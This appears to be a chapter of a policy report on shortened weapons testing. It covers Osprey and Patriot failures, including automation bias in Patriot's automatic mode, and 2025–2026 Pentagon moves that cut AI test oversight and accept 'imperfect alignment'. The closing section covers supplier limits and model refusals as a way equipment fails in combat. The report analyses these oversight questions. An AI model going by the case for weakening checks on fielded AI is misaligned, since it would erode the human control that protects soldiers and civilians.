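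Norman Augustine, another panel member and a former head of Lockheed Martin, said at the same hearing that developing an aircraft took a little over four years when he began his career. By 2001, he said, the average was nine years, and 18 was not unheard of. He agreed that long delays create pressure to hurry, because the old aircraft wear out during the wait for new ones.

### Redesign and service since 2007

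The panel wanted to cut production to the minimum that would keep the line open and spend the savings on repairs and tests. It also recommended a roomier nacelle, an independent audit of the flight-control software, more fast-descent flights and a cockpit warning. Test flying resumed in 2002 and established both the boundary of vortex ring state and a way out of it. Laird (2025) points out in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* that tilting the rotors forward by about 15 degrees takes an Osprey out of that state. A conventional helicopter cannot do this. The Marine Corps declared its first Ospreys ready for operations in 2007, 15 years after the original date.

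Four V-22 crashes between 2022 and 2023 killed 20 service members, and two critical reviews of the aircraft appeared on the same day in December 2025. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that serious accident rates in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 were between 36 and 88 per cent above each service's average for the previous eight years. Of the 79 risks to the aircraft and its systems that the programme had assessed since 2010, 34 were still unresolved. The Navy's review, summarised in Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025), concluded that risk had been accumulating "since initial fielding". Seven of the 12 most serious accidents in the previous four years had involved part failures that the programme office already knew about.

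Two of those known faults led to fatal crashes, and neither can be blamed on the test cuts of the 1990s, because the low-speed handling tests that managers cut would not have worn out a clutch or cracked a gear. The first fault is in a clutch between engine and rotor, which slips and then grabs again violently. It caused a crash that killed five Marines in California in June 2022. Engineers first saw the problem in 2010, according to The Air Current, but the Navy put no effective limit on the clutch's life until 2023. The problem occurs in assemblies that have flown more than 800 hours, and few Ospreys can have flown that long by 2000. The second fault is impurities in the steel of the gearbox gears, the likely origin of the crash that killed eight airmen off Japan in November 2023. The Navy had known about that risk for more than a decade.

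The cuts to flight testing also cannot explain most of the human error. *Osprey Aircraft*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Moldafsky, 2026), lists human error as 138 of the 242 reported causes of serious accidents. The 2025 reviews describe a failure after fielding, when officials identified risks and then took years to act on them. The Navy found that earlier inquiries in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had set up no way to track whether anyone carried out their recommendations. It expects the full gearbox repairs to take until 2034.

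The Osprey's defenders reply that its accident record is ordinary. Laird cites the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025), which counts only Class A accidents, the most serious category. From 2015 to 2024 the Marine version had 2.56 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the average of 2.67 for all Marine aircraft. GAO's comparison is less favorable, but it also includes the next most serious category and uses the Navy department's whole fleet, so both can be right. The Congressional Research Service also gives the Air Force version a rate of 11.55, seven times the Air Force average of 1.65. That version's small fleet and demanding special-operations missions may explain some of the gap.

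Laird also objects that GAO left out the lives the aircraft saves. An Osprey can lift troops out of danger faster than a helicopter, and has carried critically ill sailors more than 1,000 nautical miles to hospital in a single night. Those benefits count in judging whether the aircraft was worth having, but they are a weaker argument for skipping the descent tests, since the Osprey entered service years late anyway and its pilots needed the results.

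## The Patriot missile system: combat use outside the tested conditions

The Osprey's managers cut tests of conditions they knew pilots would meet, whereas the Patriot's conditions of use changed after its designers had decided what to build and test. The US Army developed the Patriot, its main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, to fight Soviet aircraft over Europe. In 1991 the Army used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and one missile got through because of a clock error and killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

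A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for its operators and typically eight launchers with four missiles each. Raytheon is the main contractor.

### Three missiles marked "experimental"

The original requirements included a defence against ballistic missiles, but the Army dropped it early because stopping aircraft was hard enough. *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War* (Sherman, 2003) is favourable to the programme because the Army paid for the study and it takes the viewpoint of five senior managers, but it describes an earlier attempt to save time that went badly. In 1977 the Army brought the start of production forward from 1983 to 1980 and replaced the third round of developmental and operational tests with checks on production equipment. When ordinary soldiers first operated the Patriot in the field, in 1983, it broke down so often that the Army's test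 agency stopped the trial, and the Army cancelled the planned deployment to Europe. With its largest contract at risk, Raytheon overhauled its quality control, and in 1984 the system passed a new trial, working more than 90 per cent of the time. The failed test delayed the Patriot by about a year and kept an unreliable weapon out of units.

Work on missile defence resumed in the mid-1980s. A software upgrade, PAC-1, reached units in 1988. The next version, PAC-2, added a faster fuse and a warhead with heavier fragments. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, engineers had finished PAC-2's developmental testing but not its operational testing, and the Army had three PAC-2 missiles. An official Army history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, recounts that staff at the test range unhooked all three from their instruments and sent them to Saudi Arabia with the word "experimental" still stencilled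 on their sides.

To finish the remaining work sooner, the Army then released new software early and ran the final tests in parallel. Raytheon moved to round-the-clock production on the basis of a phone call, weeks before it had a contract. Accounts differ on when production began. Sherman says February 1989, with the first missiles due in early 1991, while the Army history and Lang (2011), in *PAC-3*, say it began only after the invasion. By January 1991 the factories had shipped 424 PAC-2s to the Gulf.

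The Patriot's PAC-2 missile was designed to intercept the Soviet SS-21 and SS-23, which fly at roughly 1,600 to 1,800 metres a second. In combat it faced Iraq's Al-Hussein, a target its designers had discounted, which reached 2,000 to 2,200 metres a second. Iraq had built the Al-Hussein by lengthening its older Scuds and lightening their warheads to gain range. The missile also tended to break up on the way down, so five missiles could look like 15 on radar. Engineers changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict to keep up.

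There was a good argument for this haste, since holding the PAC-2 back until operational testing was complete would have left Israeli cities and Saudi airfields without any missile defence for the whole war.

### The clock error at Dhahran

The Patriot's computer uses a missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where the missile will appear next. It then examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

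The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. The program multiplied this count by one tenth to get seconds. A binary computer cannot store one tenth exactly, because its binary expansion (0.000110011001100...) repeats forever, as one third does in decimals, and the Patriot's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) lists errors that match a register that uses one bit for the sign and 23 for the fraction, and cuts off the rest. With that layout, the stored number is 838,860 divided by 8,388,608, about 0.000000095 less than one tenth.

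Multiplying the clock count by this number also multiplies the shortfall. In eight hours the clock ticks 288,000 times, so the shortfall grows to 288,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.0275 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel a considerable distance.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
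| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere in the report, GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, which would make the last figure about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the outcome. Officials in the Patriot project office said the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours. GAO does not explain why the clock error did not cancel when the computer subtracted one reading from the other. Presumably some part of the program treated the two readings differently.

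The error was harmless in the use the Army had planned for. Patriot units in Europe were supposed to move often and run for only a few hours at each site, defending against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. After four hours, the shift for an aircraft at that speed would be about 9 metres. In the Gulf, batteries guarded bases and cities from fixed positions, and many hours could pass between restarts.

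Israeli users noticed the drift first because they had attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had recorders but did not use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February 1991 the project office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Its engineers confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. But Army officials assumed that other units did not run the system for eight hours continuously, and nobody used the Israeli figure to calculate that the shift would reach 50 per cent, and tracking would fail, after 20 hours. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

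On 25 February, the battery protecting the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. The battery could not track the Scud and did not fire. The Scud hit a warehouse that the Army was using as a barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97. The corrected software arrived the next day, after a delay in arranging wartime transport.

The 3/n rule does not help with a fault like this one. A thousand trials on a freshly started system would all have passed, even though the system would have failed every time after a day of running. The testers needed one long run, but the Army carried out an endurance test only after the disaster.

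Hurry was therefore only part of the cause. The computer's limited precision dated from the 1970s, and a longer test programme based on the expected few hours of use would also have missed the fault. A slower deployment might have given testers time to observe how units defended a fixed site and reproduce those conditions on a range. Programmers corrected the software five days after the Israeli data arrived, but the system still failed because the correction was delivered slowly and the warning did not specify how many hours of running were too long. An order to restart every eight hours would probably have let the battery track the Scud and fire at it.

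### How many Scuds did the Patriot stop?

Even if the system had fired, it might have missed. The Army estimated the Patriot's success rate at 96 per cent in March 1991, then lowered the estimate to 69 per cent that May and to 59 per cent in April 1992. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999) as members of a panel appointed by the American Physical Society.

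Patriots engaged about 44 Scuds. The batteries kept no continuous records, so the Army judged most engagements by craters, debris and occasional printouts. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer examined about a third of the engagements days or weeks later, often after people had filled in the craters. The Army also counted a lack of ground damage as evidence of success, so an incomplete search could raise the number of recorded successes. The operators' screens could also be wrong. The programme's chief engineer told GAO that the system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the required miss distance.

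GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled Scud in about 9 per cent of engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent. GAO concluded that the data could not show whether the remaining engagements had succeeded or failed.

Two MIT researchers, Theodore Postol and George Lewis, used television footage to assess the engagements. Video frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and a Scud travels about 70 metres between them, whereas a Patriot warhead has to explode within 5 to 10 metres of its target. The footage can show a large miss but cannot confirm a kill. Postol and Lewis counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the apparent gap was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. They scored 27 to 29 of the engagements, and their results contradicted the Army's. Sullivan and colleagues found most of the objections to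 the method weak. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

The low estimates have better support, though nobody can be sure without recordings. It is equally hard to say how much the rush to field the system contributed. Full operational testing would have tried the PAC-2 against the missiles its designers expected, so the break-up of the Al-Hussein would probably still have been a surprise.

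Some of the Patriot's benefit did not depend on hitting missiles. The United States was pressing Israel not to retaliate, because retaliation might have split the coalition against Iraq, and the offer of Patriot batteries gave the Israeli government something to show its public. Sherman considers this the system's most important contribution. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army came home overconfident about the system and so relied too much on its automatic mode.

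### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

By the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the Army also had the PAC-3, which destroys a missile by hitting it directly and has a smaller margin for error. The Arms Control Association reported that the PAC-3 missed only one of ten targets in developmental testing but had problems in every operational test between February and May 2002. Officials judged the problems minor and chose to fix them while production continued.

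The Patriot did well against missiles this time. The Defense Science Board (2005), an outside adviser to the Pentagon, found that crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles did any damage, though they were fairly slow and did not break up.

The first friendly aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

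The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributory factors. Programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited,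 the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes.

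After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired a PAC-3 missile as soon as it was ready. When the missile switched on its own seeker, it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile and destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

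The safeguard that commanders improvised after the first accident thus helped to cause the second. They had introduced it within ten days, during a war, and it gave an order about readiness the effect of an order to fire. A short drill with a false track might have revealed this problem. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

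### Why the operators did not stop it

The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. A Raytheon engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude, almost anything on the radar would be hostile, and a mistaken shot mattered little compared with a missed warhead. The Patriot works much lower, among airliners, friendly jets and radar clutter.

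Early studies, including Hawley's, found that the automatic mode handled ambiguous targets poorly, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed with ballistic missiles, because engaging one takes too many fast steps for people to perform by hand. Near misses with friendly aircraft were reported in 1991. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode, but by his account the warning had no effect. After the 2003 accidents, a specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

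Hawley argues that automation changes the operator's job into one that people do poorly. Someone who used to direct each engagement now watches a screen for hours, waiting for a rare error. As their attention fades, they lose track of what is going on, and when something does go wrong, they have only seconds to work it out. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People also learn to trust the machine after long spells without an error, and this habit carries over to AI decision tools.

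This makes training more important as automation increases, yet after 1991 the Army shortened Patriot training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. The remaining training was mostly drills in set procedures. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic, even with someone at the controls. He doubts that even good training makes people reliable supervisors.

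Trusting the Patriot computer's missile identifications was especially dangerous in 2003 because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would have raised about ten false alarms in the whole war, and more than half of the missile symbols that crews saw would have been friendly aircraft. In a massed missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, nearly every missile symbol would be correct at the same error rate. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that the automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks and were a poor match for this war.

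Crews still need automation because, as Hawley accepts, people could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles unaided. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That reduced the risk to aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them at defended areas.

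### What longer testing would have changed

Only some of the causes in 2003 had to do with haste. The missing communications equipment and the standby procedure did, and the missing codes may have resulted from the missing equipment. But the Patriot had been in service for almost two decades, and the Army had had 11 years since Hawley's warning to retrain its crews and reconsider the automatic mode. The encrypted IFF system had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board could not explain why nobody had fixed it. More tests would have added evidence of a fault that officials already knew about.

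Testers would also have struggled to measure the risk. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate was no higher than that would take about 60,000 test flights without a mistaken shot, more than the coalition flew in the war. But a few flights that recreated the conditions for the fault, with launchers disabled, would probably have revealed it, because a jet descending towards a battery with a dead transponder met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

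However, somebody has to identify those conditions early enough to act. Hawley complains that the Pentagon leaves most serious evaluation to formal tests just before a milestone, when there is neither time nor money to redesign anything. He thinks developers can often judge how well people and automation work together only by trying prototypes with expert users. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise attributes the 2003 shootdowns to flawed acquisition and software development, not just operator error.

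The Army afterwards added oversight to firing decisions and began teaching Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before, and that operators still made similar mistakes in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

Friendly fire has continued with other air-defence systems. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, a week after its strike group arrived there. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic. Less has been established about the 2026 war with Iran. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports US Central Command's preliminary assessment that another American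 aircraft mistakenly targeted an F-16 whose pilot ejected on 4 December. That would rule out a ground-based system like the Patriot, but the full investigation is still under way. Slayton also counts three F-15s lost to friendly fire in the war's first weeks, but gives no cause to compare with those of the 2003 incidents.

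## Which checks on military AI are now being shortened

In the Osprey and Patriot cases, managers and commanders shortened the checks on one weapon at a time. In 2025 and 2026, the Pentagon's leaders loosened them for many weapons and much of its AI at once, largely by memorandum. The memoranda are public, so the orders in them are fairly clear, but far less is public about what testers and units have done since.

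### The January 2026 memorandum

In the Department of War's AI strategy, signed on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells officials to eliminate "blockers". He names test and evaluation, certification, data sharing, contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it may run on a military network. Hegseth probably counts testing rules among the obstacles, rather than only asking officials to clear away whatever delays testing, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". In a speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said of the same list that "we are blowing up these barriers".

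The checks are being shortened mainly through a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The board may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and it refers other obstacles to more senior officials. The memorandum does not require it to publish its reasons or to tell units which tests were skipped on their new equipment.

Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Security approval, integration and any testing have to fit into that month. Running the 300 error-free trials needed to rule out an error rate above 1 per cent would mean ten a day, with no time for repairs. That pace is easy if a computer can run and mark the trials, but hard if each one needs a crew of soldiers and a live jammer. Testers also lack a mature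 procedure, because the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative models for now.

Progress reports under the memorandum cover how fast systems are deployed and how long operational cycles take. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects the mission. Hegseth does not ask for a count of errors or accidents, though a tool that misled its users should eventually score badly on mission effect.

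Hegseth tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, read this as a preview of how the Pentagon will weigh speed against security when Congress tells it to. Hegseth does not define alignment. If he uses the word as AI researchers do, he is accepting some misalignment in fielded systems. If he means agreement among offices, as officials sometimes do, he is saying only that nobody should wait for every signature. On either reading, he applies one judgment to all military AI, from programs that draft travel orders to programs that direct drones, although errors in directing drones can do far more harm.

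Some of the barriers were worth removing. The memorandum calls for faster reciprocity between security approvals, so that one office can accept another's approval of the same program instead of repeating the work. This loses little evidence. Better access to operational data helps testers as much as developers, and one of the seven lead projects is meant to improve simulation. Slowness is also a problem. In July 2026 GAO found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and that some of its most expensive programmes were postponing milestones again.

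Hegseth gave the general argument in a November 2025 speech quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This trade is sensible if the acquisition risk is a cancelled project or wasted money and delay would leave units with worse equipment. It is less sensible when a test is skipped, because a fault that nobody looked for turns up in combat and becomes an operational risk.

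This evidence shows what Hegseth ordered, but it does not establish that the board has waived any particular test or that new models reach units within 30 days. GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, did not result from the memorandum, because Hegseth had announced it the month before. The drive for speed has produced new rules as well as removing old ones. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026.

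### Who may waive what

The board's power stops where federal law begins. Different officials can set aside different checks, and Congress learns about some waivers but not others.

| Check | Source of the rule | Who may waive it | What Congress must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing before full production of a major weapon | Federal law | Not the Barrier Removal Board | The test director's findings |
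| Live-fire testing | Federal law | The Secretary of Defense; in wartime the President may suspend the law | The Secretary's certification that tests would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need | Written notice within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration |
| AI test procedures in Pentagon manuals | Pentagon policy | The Barrier Removal Board | Nothing, under the January memorandum |

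Much military AI probably falls in the last row, since the Pentagon often adds it to equipment already in service. If the imagined drone's target-recognition tool were added this way, the amount of testing it gets would depend on policies that the board can waive.

Congress tried to add a check in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the act requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the major AI systems in use by January 2028. By that second deadline, a model that reached units in February 2026 would be nearly two years old, and under the 30-day rule its successors would have replaced it long before. The act also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool used by 60 specialists might escape assessment even if its errors were serious.

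The same act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026, with a report due in January 2027. It gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. By the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had met the April deadline, though it has no duty to announce the committee.

### A smaller operational test office

The cuts to the operational test office are among the few changes shown to have taken place. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It then had 94 people, according to Military Times, so the order cut its staff by about half. Authorised civilian posts fell by about three-quarters, from 126 to 30. Hegseth's memo also ended all contractor support within seven days. He wrote that a review had found redundant and non-statutory work that slowed the delivery of weapons,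 and he put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Although the list was down from 265 programmes a year earlier, the number of programmes per staff member rose from about 2.8 to 3.8 under the new staff ceiling. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database.

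Military Times also reports concerns about gaps in electronic warfare, the field that covers jamming. Such gaps make it less likely that anyone will insist on using a live jammer when a service tests a recall order. The reorganisation also closed the directorate for emerging technologies, although new cyber and space units gained staff faster than most of the office.

The services still have their own test teams, which do most of the work, but the independent office that checks them has shrunk. The office was valuable because it demanded inconvenient tests that a service had left out, such as the mass parachute drop from the C-17 or the long carry before firing a Javelin. It can still do this, but its smaller staff have less time to read a test plan closely enough to notice what is missing.

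Oversight has a particular gap in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts, and the laws on its duties do not explicitly mention these efforts. Staff worried that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but did not say that any service had done so.

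GAO's evidence of added risk comes largely from the people who remain in the office, who have an interest in its size. The list is 92 programmes shorter partly because some had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the reduction does not mean that 92 weapons went unexamined. GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the old office would have caught, but this is only mildly reassuring because an office with fewer people will also document fewer faults.

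The Pentagon's testing policies did need reform. In December 2025 GAO found that the policies for the acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect good commercial practice, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and gathering users' opinions as the design develops. But cutting staff does not by itself make tests earlier or more frequent. In a letter published in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees pointed out that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations.

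The letter comes from opponents of the cuts, but it also cites the 2026 defence act, which now obliges the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its statutory work. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The signatories conclude that the Pentagon is not meeting its duty. GAO made no formal recommendation, and in June the office was still analysing its own workload. The signatories also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge.

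### Directive 3000.09 and the tools it leaves out

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this standard, a commander may judge the situation, launch the weapon and let it choose its targets without a person approving each shot. The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment taking the place of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

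The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves autonomous weapons for development and oversees the Barrier Removal Board. Since August 2025, the Pentagon's chief AI office, which is judged by speed under the January memorandum, has reported to the same official. One person can hold all three responsibilities honestly, but Congress created the operational test office because it distrusted this kind of arrangement.

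The directive applies to weapons, and its senior review does not cover decision-support tools, which recommend targets but do not carry out attacks. Suppose a program ranks 200 buildings by how likely they are to hold rocket launchers, and officers with one minute to review each building approve nearly all of the top 50. The program has shaped the attack about as much as an autonomous weapon would have, yet the directive does not require the three officials to review it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. In a letter, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked about targeting recommendations as well as autonomous weapons. Applying the full review to every planning tool would be slow, so a revised directive would need to distinguish tools that recommend targets from those that forecast supplies.

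On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

NSPM-11 orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available "without delay". But it also requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it. It calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", but does not specify how quickly the correction must work, which matters most if drones are already attacking.

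The memorandum also cancelled its 2024 predecessor from the Biden administration. That memorandum's companion framework had required agencies to assess and test AI before high-impact uses. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened adoption with ideological mandates. NSPM-11 ordered a replacement governance policy within 90 days. How much of the old framework's protection has been lost depends on that policy and on a classified annex.

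Congress may write some of these rules into law. A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would make the directive's review a statutory requirement, require a means of stopping an autonomous weapon, and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also give the operational test office the new task of examining whether such systems keep working against an enemy who adapts. The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate version would become law.

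### Guidance with few people to apply it

The Pentagon has also had principles for "responsible AI" since 2020 and, since 2022, a plan with 64 lines of work for applying them. The principles include reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviewed what the department had done with them. Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. The chief AI office issues guidance, but the services and agencies have to carry it out.

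GAO found problems with staffing and coordination. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Bureaucracy Times, a minor outlet, adds in *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) that nearly half of the Pentagon's 2022 oversight plan was unfinished and that the main coordinating council had gone months without meeting. GAO recommended that the chief AI officer decide how often the council meets and who does what.

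The auditors also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) notes that the projects included target recognition. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, and a project may have been well tested under requirements worded differently from the tenets. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because someone in each project ought to know whether monitoring is planned.

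GAO traces the difficulties back to 2022, so the January memorandum cannot be their whole cause. It also cannot be the main reason that only three posts had been filled by February 2026, a month after it was signed. The Pentagon was already slow to build this check before its leaders made speed the priority. GAO treats responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, reasoning that soldiers are more willing to use tools they have reason to trust.

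In his January speech, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" capabilities that the military employs securely and within the law. He presented this as a rejection of social ideology, but the new definition also drops explicit mention of reliability. The older principles may still apply, because his memorandum told the chief AI office to bring existing guidance into line and did not cancel it outright.

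### Britain and China

Other countries publish less about their test rules. The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, requires project teams to manage an AI system's risks throughout its life and to name senior officers responsible for them, but largely leaves the amount of testing to the project. China's military introduced regulations in 2022 on how equipment is tested, covering performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service, but it has published nothing comparable to the American manuals on how testers should examine a learned system. China's government called for human control over military AI in a 2021 position paper, but such statements are poor evidence of what its testers do. Outsiders therefore cannot say with confidence whether China tests military AI more or less thoroughly than the United States.

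### May a supplier limit what its model is used for?

If the Pentagon takes a model within 30 days of release, the company that built it will usually know more than any military tester about where it fails. This gives practical importance to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The January memorandum calls for models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and requires "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercive action against a leading American technology firm.

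The surveillance safeguard concerned civil liberties, while Anthropic's case on weapons was largely about reliability. The company held that current models are not dependable enough to select and attack targets without a human decision. American policy does not forbid such weapons if they pass the 3000.09 review, so the company's limit was stricter than the government's. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and without agreement a contract that bans them is hard to apply. For example, a commander who launches drones with a list of permitted targets has made a human decision, but it may not be the kind of decision Anthropic meant.

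Manufacturers routinely limit how their products are used. A helicopter's maker, for example, states the heaviest load it can safely lift, and nobody regards this as interference in military affairs. A commander can exceed that limit in an emergency, but may be unable to override an AI supplier's limits, because the supplier can train a model to refuse a task or cut off access to it. For a unit in combat, a refusal is another way the equipment can fail. The Pentagon can also argue that elected governments and their commanders are accountable for the use of force, and that a company should not be able to veto lawful operations.

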